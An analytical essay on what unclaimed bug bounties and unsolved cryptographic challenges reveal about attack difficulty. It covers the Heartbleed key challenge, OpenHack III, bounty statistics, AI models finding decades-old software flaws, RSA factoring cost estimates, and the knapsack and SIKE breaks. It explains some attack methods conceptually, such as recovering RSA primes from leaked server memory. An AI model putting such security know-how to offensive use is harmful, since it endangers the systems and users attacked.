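Hours spent searching are the hardest of these to obtain. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, analysed 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne but had no data on how long anyone had spent searching. Methods are easier to record because a sponsor can ask entrants what they did. A list of methods can also expose a mistake that more hours would not correct, such as looking for the wrong thing.

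### The Heartbleed challenge

In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, widely used software for encrypting web traffic. A browser could send a server a short "heartbeat" message, state its length, and get the message back. The server did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 65,535, and receive whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory.

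Passwords and login cookies leaked this way. The worst leak would be the server's private key, because anyone who had it could impersonate the website. If keys could leak, nearly every affected site would have to replace its security certificate and revoke the old one, and the revocation system was not designed to handle that many.

Engineers at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, spent several days testing whether Heartbleed could expose a server's private key. They had a theoretical reason to think it might not. Their web server, NGINX, loads its key when it starts, which puts the key at a low address in memory, and Heartbleed reads only upwards from the incoming message. They logged the address of every request and never saw one below the key. They also attacked their own test server, saved gigabytes of responses and searched them for the key without finding it.

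In *Answering the Critical Question* (11 April 2014), Cloudflare judged that stealing a key from most NGINX servers was "at least extremely hard and, likely, impossible". It would not rule it out, so it put a vulnerable server online and invited the public to take the server's key.

The first key arrived about nine hours later, from the software engineer Fedor Indutny. Sullivan reported in *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge* that Indutny had sent at least 2.5 million requests that day. Ilkka Mattila of Finland's national cyber security centre succeeded 50 minutes after him, having sent about 100,000. Over five days Cloudflare saw more than 75 million attacks, received 8,000 submissions and listed 14 winners.

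Cloudflare attributed its engineers' failure to their test server, which was on a local machine and handled little encrypted traffic, whereas the public server was busy. As a server handles more traffic, it leaves more intermediate results of its calculations in the part of memory that Heartbleed can read.

The engineers had also searched for the key itself, but the leak exposed one of the numbers used to make it. An RSA key is built from two large secret primes whose product is public, so anyone who finds one prime can divide the product by it to get the other, then calculate the private key. Most winners therefore treated every 128-byte block in the responses as a number and tested whether it was one of the primes.

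Indutny explains in *Cracking Cloudflare's heartbleed challenge* that he did not look for the stored key because the server loads it only at start-up and it may be encrypted. He looked for the primes instead, which have to be in memory for the server to work, and needed three hours and some luck.

Cloudflare was right about the stored key but overlooked the copies that OpenSSL makes while using it. Rubin Xu, a Cambridge PhD student and the third winner, describes his search in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Heartbleed and RSA private keys*. He looked for other values that OpenSSL calculates from the key in advance and found none, as Cloudflare's theory predicted. But he did find one of the primes, because OpenSSL sometimes released a block of memory without erasing it.

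Xu also used a mathematical method that needs only part of a prime. Of the 10,000 responses he collected, 242 contained a usable fragment, or about one in 41. According to Cloudflare, he recovered the challenge key from the first 50 responses. Indutny had sent 50,000 times as many requests. His total may include requests he didn't need, so the two figures are not quite comparable, but they show why a count of attempts means little without knowing the method. Cloudflare eventually estimated that a dedicated attacker could take a key within two hours.

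The engineers' two mistakes are hard to separate. They might have missed a leaked prime in their own saved responses because they were not looking for one. Before he attempted the challenge, Xu had extracted keys from his own test server after a few days' work. This suggests that looking for the right thing mattered at least as much as traffic.

Suppose Cloudflare had put an equally quiet server online and nobody had taken the key. Some entrants might have generated the necessary traffic themselves, so f would have been above zero. Let f be 0.2 for the quiet server and 0.95 for the busy one, with t = 0.95, m = 1 and c = 0.95 for both. An unclaimed result would then have had a likelihood ratio of 7 on the busy server and 1.2 on the quiet one. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that keys could leak, and who assumed the quiet server was a realistic test, would have lowered that estimate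 to 12%, when the result justified lowering it only to 45%.

The server's log could have shown millions of failed attacks either way, and site owners would have had a persuasive but mistaken reason to keep their old keys. Cloudflare had at least started replacing its customers' keys before it knew whether attackers could steal them.

### OpenHack III and the later break

OpenHack III ended with its prizes of up to $50,000 unclaimed. The servers ran PitBull, a product from Argus Systems Group that restricts what even an administrator can do. eWeek's *Heres The Openhack III Deal* explains that Argus designed and set up the whole site, and the magazine audited the test.

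Here the partial successes are more useful than the headcount. On ordinary Unix, anyone who gains access to root, the administrator account, controls the machine. Dyck (2001), in *Openhack III Undefeated*, reported that attackers had obtained root-level access on both machines that allowed logins, although eWeek was not sure which flaws they had used. Another attacker got into the domain name server through a flaw in its mail software with no publicly known exploit. PitBull still stopped them from changing the protected files. So skilled people took part and got far enough to test the defence the contest was about, unlike the entrants in Swiss Post's 2019 intrusion test, who never got past the outer layer.

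The participants had hardly tested the kernel, though. During the second week, Rapoza (2001), in *Close Calls, But No Cracks*, called a direct attack on it the most promising tactic under discussion. Several participants had found potential flaws in the kernel of Solaris, one of the operating systems in use, but he doubted that they had enough time left. The unclaimed prize was therefore fairly good evidence that root access alone would not defeat PitBull, but much weaker evidence that a kernel attack would fail. Lundquist (2001), writing for the magazine in *The Meaning of Openhack III*, expected that somebody would eventually get into this type of system.

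Somebody succeeded within three months. *'Hacking Challenge' Winners Allege $43,000 Contest Rip-Off* (Poulsen, 2002) describes the last two of Argus's five challenges. In March 2001, a hacker called Bladez took control of a machine protected by an early version of a related product, PitBull LX, but missed the deadline by four hours, so the prize officially went unclaimed even though the attack had worked. In April, a Polish group of four called Last Stage of Delirium built a copy of the target and took complete control of the real one less than 24 hours after the contest opened. The group spent under 100 hours of work in total, compared with 17 days of attacks by at least 100,000 people.

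The four people who broke PitBull in April attacked the kernel. Rapoza (2001), in *Latest PitBull Attack Holds Lessons for IT*, traced the flaw to a security advisory for another operating system, NetBSD, which stated that the version of Solaris for x86 processors was also vulnerable. NetBSD made its own repairs on 16 and 17 January, while OpenHack III was running, according to the copy of the advisory that eric posted to the Bugtraq mailing list. Argus had no customers using PitBull on that version of Solaris and had stopped reviewing its code. The flaw was specific to x86 processors, so it may not have worked against the OpenHack servers. But the April break shows that a kernel attack, which OpenHack's participants had run out of time for, was practical for the right four people once they had a kernel flaw to work with.

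### What the records of bug bounties show

A few people find a large share of the flaws in most bounties. Zhao, Grossklags and Chen (2014), in *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors in a web vulnerability disclosure*, examined three and a half years of data from Wooyun, then the main Chinese platform for reporting website flaws, where 3,254 people had filed 16,446 reports. According to Dark Reading's *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures*, the researchers divided these people into two groups that each found roughly half of the flaws. The larger group had 3,063 members, who averaged three reports each. The other 191 people therefore averaged about 40.

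A sponsor needs the wider crowd as well as the top researchers. Most of Wooyun's top contributors specialised in two common kinds of website flaw, while the larger group found more of the unusual ones, such as errors in a program's logic. Maillart and colleagues also argue for large crowds. In their data, a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds, and each person found only a limited number of flaws in any one programme. They infer that each researcher has slightly different skills and soon runs out of flaws that those skills can find. The comparison was not controlled, and programmes with more code or higher rewards probably attract more people and also have more flaws to find. Even so, ten people working 100 hours between them may well check for more kinds of flaw than one person working 100 hours alone.

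Across the 35 programmes, the number of finds per week also fell, roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. By week 100, the rate was about 16% of the week 1 rate. If that curve held from the first day, ten months would produce about four times as many finds as one month. This supports Lie and Satyanarayanan's doubt that surviving ten months makes a system ten times as secure.

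The decline has two possible causes. Flaws may be getting scarcer, which is good news for the sponsor, or researchers may have left. Maillart and colleagues found evidence that researchers leave for newer programmes. In their simplest model, each new programme launched in a given month reduced reports to each existing programme by about 1.2 that month. A bounty that drew no reports in its third year may therefore have had very little searching that year. The sponsor has much better evidence that flaws are scarce if finds have fallen while the number of active participants has held steady.

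Comparing the flaws that separate groups find is another check, and it doesn't require estimating hours. Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, then count how many of them turn up in a second catch. Suppose two groups search a program separately and each finds 20 flaws. If 16 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20/16, or 25, and the groups have found 24 of them. If only two are the same, the estimated total is 200 and the groups have found 38. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. When some are easier, both groups tend to find those, and the estimate is too low.

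People who report browser flaws to bounty programs rarely find the same ones. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, analysed thousands of reports about Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. Although 1,297 outside researchers had reported flaws in Chromium's stable releases and 413 in Firefox's, a second person independently reported only 8.6% of the flaws in Chromium's and 9.3% of those in Firefox's. This is partly because developers fix flaws after an average of about 81 days for Chromium and 74 for Firefox, which leaves little time for a second discovery. Even so, more than 90% of these flaws would have stayed unreported for at least that long without the one person who found each of them.

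Atefi and colleagues also found that the kinds of flaw outside researchers report differ significantly from the kinds attackers exploit. Some of the hours spent on a bounty therefore provide little evidence about the attacks people fear.

### Why smaller payments matter

An unclaimed top reward is better evidence that an attack is impractical if the bounty regularly pays for minor flaws, because those payments show that the bounty is active. The findings that Swiss Post confirmed in 2026 show the same for its bounty.

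Suppose an observer can't tell whether a bounty is active or neglected. The probability d of detecting a flaw of the most serious kind is 0.7 if the bounty is active and 0.05 if it is neglected. If the two are equally likely, the average d is 0.375, and an unclaimed top reward gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6 in favor of there being no such flaw. A steady record of smaller payments might raise the probability that the bounty is active to 95%. The average d would then be 0.67, and the same unclaimed reward would give a ratio of 3.0.

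Payments for minor flaws are evidence of skilled effort only if those flaws are related to the serious one. Payments for misconfigured web pages show that the sponsor is handling reports, but not that anybody who can build an exploit chain is taking part. Payments for flaws that could form part of such a chain are much more informative. The Project Zero Prize did not receive even flaws of that kind. A long list of minor flaws may also mean that the code is poor, which would make a serious flaw more likely. An observer should count that separately, in the prior.

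### Flaws that nobody found for decades

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find and exploit software flaws with little human help. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several flaws that had gone unnoticed for many years. The researchers gave the model a program's source code, asked it to find a vulnerability and let it experiment. They directed each run to a different file so that the runs would not all find the same flaw.

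One of the flaws was in FFmpeg, a video-processing program that is among the most thoroughly tested in the world. FFmpeg numbers the slices that make up each frame and uses 65,535 as a marker for "no slice". Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so none of them gets that number. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice is numbered 65,535, and FFmpeg writes data outside its allotted memory. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became exploitable in 2010.

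Researchers had tested FFmpeg with millions of randomly generated files, a technique called fuzzing, but a random file is extremely unlikely to contain a frame that triggers this flaw. The millions of attempts therefore all failed for the same reason and amounted to almost no search for it. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, because they think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

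The oldest flaw was in networking code added in 1998 to OpenBSD, an operating system. A remote attacker could combine two normally harmless mistakes to crash the machine. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The fair figure is the cost of the whole search, and $20,000 is still small for a flaw that had survived 27 years in a system whose developers are known for their attention to security.

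A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, may have been even easier to find. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* traces the code to the University of Michigan. MIT, which used the same code, repaired its copy in 2007, but FreeBSD imported an unrepaired copy in 2008. The article argues that the model merely retrieved the 2007 repair from its training data. This fairly challenges Carlini and colleagues' view that finding an unknown flaw must show genuine ability, but it does not establish how the model found this one. The article's account is more worrying than theirs for anyone judging an unclaimed prize because, if it is right, anyone could have found the flaw since 2008 by comparing the two copies, and apparently nobody did.

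These examples attracted attention because they were old, so they can't show how common such flaws are. Anthropic (2026) gives some idea of the scale, reporting that its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms that Anthropic had engaged reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, whose developers had repaired 629. The number of repairs is the most reliable of these figures, because the developers had no stake in the models' reputation.

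### What cheap search does to old and new prizes

An unclaimed prize is some evidence of what an attack cost with the tools searchers had at the time. Suppose a flaw would have taken a specialist 500 hours to find, at $250 an hour. The search would have cost $125,000, so a $100,000 reward could reasonably have gone unclaimed for years. If an automated search can now find the same flaw for $20,000, that evidence is out of date. The same would be true of an unclaimed prize for breaking a 56-bit key after computing became a hundred times cheaper.

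Such results can go out of date quickly. Carlini and colleagues gave two models a set of flaws already found in Firefox and asked for working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. A challenge that went unclaimed in early 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker with Mythos Preview could do. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners and open-source developers, so most entrants in a public contest that spring could not have used it.

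Cheap searches by AI models could make future unclaimed prizes more informative because they leave much better records. A sponsor can state which model searched which files, how many times and at what cost. No one knows that much about the crowd at OpenHack III. If one run in a thousand finds a given flaw, which is roughly what happened with OpenBSD, a second search of 1,000 runs would miss it 37% of the time, and one of 3,000 runs would miss it 5% of the time. At $20 a run, the larger search would cost $60,000.

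Those percentages assume independent runs, but a hundred entrants who all use the same model will tend to miss the same flaws. Carlini and colleagues also concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because a tool can automatically confirm that such an error is real. No comparable tool can check whether a voting system's proof allows somebody to alter votes. An observer should therefore raise f a good deal for memory errors in published code and less for design flaws, unless there is evidence that automated search finds those too.

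### Machine-written reports

AI has also made it easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used data-transfer program curl, started a bug bounty for it in April 2019 and ended the bounty in January 2026. LWN reports that he first added a form requiring people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

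In a post quoted by LWN, Stenberg wrote that worthless submissions took "a serious mental toll" and sometimes required a long time to disprove. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the reward for giving people too strong an incentive to invent problems. But *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

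A flood of bad reports makes the number of submissions an even worse measure of effort. It also lowers c, because tired reviewers may dismiss a real flaw among the invented ones. If they reject one in four valid reports, d can't exceed 0.75 and the likelihood ratio can't exceed 4, however thorough the search was.

Valid reports can overwhelm reviewers too. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits how many flaws it can disclose, and the outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates by November 2026. A bounty with a similar backlog may already have received a report that deserves its top reward, so an observer should ask how many reports await review before treating the reward as unclaimed.

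## What unsolved cryptographic challenges show

An unsolved cryptographic challenge is easier to interpret than an unclaimed software bounty, where an observer has to guess how much skilled work went into the search and whether the rules allowed the right attack. The number or key that the sponsor publishes is the whole problem, so solvers don't have to configure a server or get past an outer layer of defence first. Anyone can check a solution in moments. If the challenge has instances of increasing difficulty, the easy ones also show how quickly the work grows before anyone attempts the hard ones.

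In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is a 260-digit product of two primes that had been on a public list, unfactored, since the 1990s. As Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains, confirming his claim took a single division. He could not have guessed the answer, as the winner of the Q-Day Prize may have done, because there are more than 10^127 primes of that length. For a challenge like this, m and the acceptance part of c are close to 1. Most of the doubt concerns f, the chance that the people searching find a working method.

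### RSA-129 and the 40 quadrillion years

In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in Scientific American introduced RSA encryption and printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit product of two secret primes. RSA's inventors offered $100 for decrypting it. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors, estimated that factoring even a 125-digit product would take 40 quadrillion years on a computer that could multiply two such numbers in a nanosecond.

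The RSA-129 challenge, published in 1977, went unsolved for 17 years. In 1994 Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland factored its 129-digit number with the help of about 600 volunteers, whose computers worked on it for eight months. The decrypted message read "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage". The computation took about 5,000 MIPS-years, where one MIPS-year is a year's work for a computer that executes a million instructions per second.

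Most of the error in Rivest's estimate came from the method it assumed, though people often tell this story as a lesson about faster computers. His estimate implies about 10^33 multiplications. The inventors' paper, published in February 1978, credited Richard Schroeppel with a method that needs roughly exp(√(ln N × ln ln N)) operations to factor a number N. For RSA-129 that is 6 × 10^17 operations, or 19,000 years for a computer performing a million per second. The true figure was about a quarter of that. Some of the agreement is luck, since the formula leaves out smaller terms and an operation isn't the same as an instruction. Even so, the formula in the 1978 paper gave a far better estimate than the one printed in the magazine.

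By 1993 the computing needed to factor RSA-129 was easy to predict. *General Purpose Factoring Records* gives 830 MIPS-years for the 120-digit RSA-120, factored that June. Schroeppel's formula makes RSA-129 about 5.3 times harder, or about 4,400 MIPS-years. The unclaimed $100 therefore showed only that nobody had yet assembled several thousand MIPS-years of computing to solve a famous puzzle, not that the message was safe for quadrillions of years.

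### The record since the prizes ended

The inventors' company published a longer list of numbers in 1991. In 2001 it added a series with fixed prizes, from $10,000 for a 576-bit number to $200,000 for a 2,048-bit one. Researchers won the prizes for the 576-bit and 640-bit numbers before the company ended the challenge in 2007.

Researchers kept factoring the challenge numbers after the prize money was gone. LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records*, a list kept at a computer science laboratory in Nancy, shows a 768-bit number factored in December 2009, the 240-digit RSA-240 in December 2019 and the 250-digit RSA-250 in February 2020. RSA-260 followed on 3 September 2026. Later that month the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored the 896-bit RSA-896, which once carried a $75,000 prize and is now the largest challenge number publicly factored. As Schneier had observed, researchers wanted to factor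 these numbers anyway, and they also had a practical use for the results. Nadia Heninger, one of the RSA-250 team, says in UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* that regular records are "necessary to update cryptographic security parameters" and recommended key sizes.

An unsolved challenge just above the current record is weak evidence of difficulty. Emmanuel Thomé, another member of that team, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take only about three times as much computation as RSA-250 and that factoring it was "certainly feasible". It remained unsolved from 2020 to 2026 because nobody with enough computers had bothered to factor it. Forecasts based on the record can also make an attack seem closer than it is. After a group factored a 307-digit number in 2007, Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007) called 1,024-bit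 RSA keys "the next hurdle". That number was about as long as a 1,024-bit key but had a special form that allows a faster method. Nineteen years later, the record for numbers without such a form is still 128 bits short of 1,024.

### How the work grows with size

All the recent records used the number field sieve, the fastest known method for large numbers of this kind. It relies on the old trick of finding two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N. For example, 10² and 3² both leave 9 when divided by 91, and 91 = 10² − 3² = (10 − 3)(10 + 3) = 7 × 13. Nobody can find such a pair directly for large numbers, so the sieve collects billions of relations between numbers that have only small prime factors. It then combines some of them so that every prime appears an even number of times, which produces a square on each side.

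Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) describes how Lu did this. His program ran mainly on GPUs, the processors used to train AI models. It collected 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct, and then solved a system of equations with 656 million rows. The whole computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, nearly four-fifths of which went to collecting relations. Lu estimated that it cost about $414,000.

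The number of steps grows approximately as

cost ∝ exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The exponent grows a little faster than the cube root of the number's length. The amount of computation rises much faster than any fixed power of the length, but much more slowly than if each extra digit multiplied it by a constant. The ratio between the computation needed for two sizes is e raised to the difference between their exponents.

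| Number | Bits | Exponent | Cost relative to RSA-896 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | 54.8 | 0.15 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 55.8 | 0.39 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 56.7 | 1 |
| RSA-1024 | 1,024 | 60.1 | 30 |
| RSA-2048 | 2,048 | 81.0 | 3.5 × 10^10 |

The first three rows can be used to check the formula. It predicts that factoring RSA-260 takes about 2.6 times as much computation as factoring RSA-250, close to Thomé's estimate of three, and that RSA-896 takes 2.6 times as much as RSA-260. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis needed ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which is 2.2 times Lu's total.

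Nobody has publicly factored RSA-1024. The exponents differ by 3.4, and e^3.4 is 30, so factoring it should take about 900 GPU-years. At Lu's price of roughly $84 per GPU-day, that comes to about $28 million. RSA-250 provides an independent check on the scaling. LORIA reports that factoring it took about 2,700 core-years, meaning years of work for one core of an ordinary processor. Scaling up by the formula gives 540,000 core-years for a 1,024-bit number, within the range of 500,000 to a million that researchers quoted in September 2026. An intelligence agency could easily afford $28 million, so the lack of a public factorization nineteen years after the $100,000 prize was withdrawn is no reason to trust a 1,024-bit key.

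For RSA-2048, the size in common use, the same calculation gives about a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs. Cook's *New RSA number factored* uses slightly different equations and estimates that a 2,048-bit key is 2^34 (about 1.7 × 10^10) times as hard to factor as RSA-260, while the formula above gives 9 × 10^10. A fivefold difference would matter at 1,024 bits but makes no practical difference at 2,048.

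The formula is well tested, but it is still a conjecture because nobody has proved that the sieve always runs this fast. In November 2026 Google claimed that an AI system had proved a growth rate with the same cube root for another factoring algorithm. Mathematicians had not yet checked the proof when Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reported it. Even if the proof is right, the constant in its formula is 105, compared with 1.923 for the sieve. For a 2,048-bit number, that bound is more steps than trying every possible divisor would take, so the proof would not show a faster way to break a real key of that size.

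The cost of each step also changes. Root.cz reports that Lu cut the practical cost of collecting relations about tenfold compared with the best public software, without any new mathematics. AI coding agents helped him move the work to GPUs and tune it. Solved challenges reflect such improvements only when someone makes the effort to solve another one, so extrapolating from the 2020 record would have greatly overstated the cost of factoring RSA-1024.

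### Elliptic curves

In 1997 Certicom, a Canadian company that sold elliptic-curve cryptography, published a similar series, with prizes of up to $100,000. Each instance gives a curve and a public key and asks for the private key. The best general method runs pseudo-random walks among the points of the curve until two of them meet. This takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys, so every two extra bits double the work. The work grows much faster with key size than it does for factoring, which is why a 256-bit elliptic-curve key can be as strong as an RSA key of about 3,000 bits.

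Chris Monico, then at the University of Notre Dame, solved a 109-bit instance in 2002 using about 10,000 computers for 549 days. Another 109-bit instance was solved in 2004. The next size up, 131 bits, carries a $20,000 prize, and nobody announced a solution in the following twenty years.

Cost explains most of why the 131-bit challenge remains unsolved. A 131-bit instance needs 2^11, or 2,048, times as many steps as a 109-bit one, or about 4.6 × 10^19. If a GPU manages five billion steps per second (an assumed figure), the job takes 290 GPU-years and costs about $9 million at Lu's price. Few people would spend that much to win $20,000. A 256-bit key needs about 2^128 steps, which even the agency with the largest budget in the world could not pay for with this method.

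### What such a series measures

A solved instance shows that an attack on that size needs no more resources than the solvers used. With a formula for how the required resources grow with size, a series of solved instances can be used to estimate what known methods would need at other sizes. The series doesn't show how likely someone is to find a better method, and unsolved instances provide little evidence about that.

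A new method helps most on the largest instances, where there are no results to reveal its advantage. In factoring, for example, the fastest general method in the 1980s was the quadratic sieve, and Schroeppel's formula estimates the work it requires. At 129 digits, that formula and the one for the number field sieve give almost the same amount of work. At 1,024 bits the number field sieve requires about 3,400 times less work, and at 2,048 bits about 800 million times less. Someone who carefully extrapolated from every number factored by 1985 would have overestimated the work needed to break a 2,048-bit key by that last factor, although the forecast would have looked accurate at every size anyone could test.

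In September 2026 researchers in San Diego and Nancy described a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key into its secret primes. The attacker needs temporary access to a service that applies the private key to any number it receives, without adding the fixed pattern, called padding, that most systems use. After a very large number of requests, the attacker can forge signatures offline. Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that the researchers did this for a 1,024-bit key with about 1,380 core-years of computing, compared with 500,000 to a million for factoring the same key. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the number of operations for a 2,048-bit key falls from 2^112 to 2^90, which is still far too many to carry out.

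The effort needed to factor RSA-1024 differs by a factor of several hundred from the effort needed to forge signatures under a 1,024-bit key, and the challenge measures only the first. In the detection formula, m is zero for the forgery. Few systems offer the access that the forgery requires, and many of those change their keys regularly, so the attack mainly affects operators of a few specialised services.

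An attacker with many targets also spends less per key than a challenge suggests, because part of the work of the number field sieve can be reused for several keys of the same length. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with the same two institutions, made each additional 1,024-bit key about 30 times cheaper to break than with earlier techniques of this kind. The results concern the cost of attacking a key length already retired from use, although the headline refers to encryption broken in seconds.

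Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm for factoring in 1994, but no quantum computer exists that can run it on a 2,048-bit number. The estimated number of physical qubits (a quantum computer's basic components) needed to do so fell from 20 million in 2019 to under a million in 2025, and *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, 2026) put it at 100,000. None of this progress has added to the list of factored numbers, and Cook remarks that quantum computers still can't factor 21 without cheating.

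### Merkle's knapsack wagers

The clearest failures of this kind of evidence come from methods that nobody had foreseen. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption scheme based on the knapsack problem, which asks which weights from a given list add up to a given total. Nobody knows a fast way to solve the problem for a long list of arbitrary weights, but it is easy if each weight is larger than all the earlier ones combined. If the weights are 2, 3, 7, 14 and 30 and the total is 24, the 30 is too heavy. The 14 must be included, because the smaller weights add up to only 12, and the 7 and the 3 must be included for the same reason.

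The recipient of a message kept an easy list of weights secret and published a disguised version that looked arbitrary to outsiders. To disguise the list, the recipient multiplied each weight by a secret number, divided the result by another secret number, and kept the remainder. Merkle offered $100 to anyone who broke the basic scheme, and Adi Shamir did so in 1982. Merkle then offered $1,000 for breaking a version that repeated the disguise many times. In 1984 Ernest Brickell broke a version with 40 rounds in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer.

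Both attacks used mathematical traces of the easy list that remained after it was disguised. Neither provided a fast method for solving arbitrary knapsacks. A graded series of challenges with ever longer lists would have been falsely reassuring, because it would have measured how hard it is to solve an arbitrary knapsack, which the attackers did not have to do.

### The SIKE challenge

Microsoft's challenge was much closer to the RSA model. SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to resist quantum computers. It was based on a 2011 proposal by David Jao and Luca De Feo and was a candidate in the competition run by NIST, the American standards institute, to choose such methods. In 2021 Microsoft, some of whose researchers had helped design SIKE, offered $5,000 for breaking a toy version with a 182-bit prime and $50,000 for one with a 217-bit prime. The smallest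 version meant for real use had a 434-bit prime.

Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto solved the 182-bit instance within months, using known methods and a great deal of computing, roughly as much as expected. The 217-bit instance remained unsolved for about a year, so the results looked as they should for a healthy graded challenge. At the end of July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack whose program solved the 217-bit instance in about six minutes on a single processor core and broke the full 434-bit version in about an hour.

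Going from 217 to 434 bits should have multiplied the work by at least 2^54, or about 18 million billion, with the previously known methods, but it multiplied the new method's running time by about ten. The earlier extrapolation was correct for the older methods but wasn't useful for judging SIKE's security.

The weakness came from extra information that SIKE's users had to publish. SIKE uses an enormous network in which each junction is an elliptic curve and each road is an isogeny, a map from one curve to another that preserves the way points add together. A user starts at a public curve, takes a secret route of many short steps and announces the curve at the end. Finding a route between two given curves is hard, and nobody knows a fast general method even now. But two people who each take a secret route also need a way to arrive at the same final curve, so each of them also published where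 their route sent certain agreed points of the starting curve.

Castryck and Decru showed how to use those points to test a guess about part of the route. They used Ernst Kani's 1997 theorem about when a two-dimensional object splits into a pair of elliptic curves. The object built from a guess splits if the guess is right and almost never splits if it is wrong. The attacker can therefore recover the route a few steps at a time, like opening a combination lock that clicks at each correct digit. In the 434-bit version, one user's route had 137 steps with about three choices each, which gives about 2^217 complete routes but only a few hundred single choices.

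In early July 2022, the open prize was only weak evidence that SIKE had no fast attack. The theorem was already 25 years old, so the attack could already have been found. If researchers working on SIKE would take ten years on average to find a flaw of this sort, the chance of finding it in the 13 months the challenge had been open was 1 − e^(−1.08/10), or about 0.10. With t and c at 0.95 and m at 1, d is 0.09 and the likelihood ratio is 1.1. An observer who initially put the probability of a fast attack at 20% should have lowered it to about 18%. Microsoft's rules, target and judging were all sound, but the prize was uninformative about new methods because discovering one takes longer than a year and $50,000 does little to speed it up.

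### What observers could have known beforehand

The knapsack scheme was four years old when Shamir broke it, and SIKE's basic design was eleven when it was broken in 2022. Factoring has interested mathematicians for centuries, and its last big general improvement, the number field sieve, dates from around 1990. A longer record without a break does lower the risk, but less than people tend to think. A rule that goes back to Laplace says that after n years without some event, the chance of at least one in the next k years is k/(n + k + 1), provided the yearly chance is constant and nothing else is known about it. After 35 years without a breakthrough in factoring, the chance of one over the next decade is 10/46, or 22%. For SIKE in 2022 it was 10/22, or 45%, so a record about three times as long only halves the risk.

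Those breakthroughs also vary in severity. New factoring methods have weakened large keys, but so far users have been able to compensate with longer ones. Longer keys don't help against the knapsack and SIKE attacks, because the computation these attacks need grows so slowly with key size. Old problems seem less likely to be broken this completely, presumably because specialists try the simplest and most damaging ideas first.

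The number of specialists who have studied a problem is harder to judge than the problem's age. Many people could have said in 2022 that SIKE had been through five years of public scrutiny in NIST's competition, but far fewer knew both how SIKE worked and the area of geometry that Kani's theorem belongs to. An observer can ask whether mathematicians from neighbouring fields have looked at a problem, but the answer will usually be a guess.

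Extra structure was the most useful warning sign, and it was visible in both cases. The knapsack designers published a list they had made from an easy one. SIKE's users published the images of points, which the hard problem does not include. In 2017 Christophe Petit had already shown that such images made some unusual variants of the scheme easier to break, and later work extended his attacks, though not to the versions SIKE used. So an observer without much mathematics can check whether a scheme gives an attacker more information than the hard problem does and, if so, discount any claim that breaking the scheme is as hard as solving the problem.

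Extra structure in a cryptographic problem is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that a practical attack exists. In the 1990s, researchers found fast attacks on two special kinds of elliptic curve, but the extra symmetry in some other curves gives an attacker only a modest speed-up. NIST's ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards use structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions with extra algebraic symmetry that keeps the keys short. In November 2026 Anthropic published an attack on them, found with AI, that would need far larger quantum computers than exist and an astronomical amount of time. According to *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？* (路老闆, 2026), Anthropic said the result had no practical effect but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and NIST said a few days later that it remained confident in its standards. Both positions are reasonable, since Anthropic's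 doubt concerns better attacks that might be found later, while NIST's confidence concerns the resources needed for the attacks known today.

### Whether decades of analysis are enough

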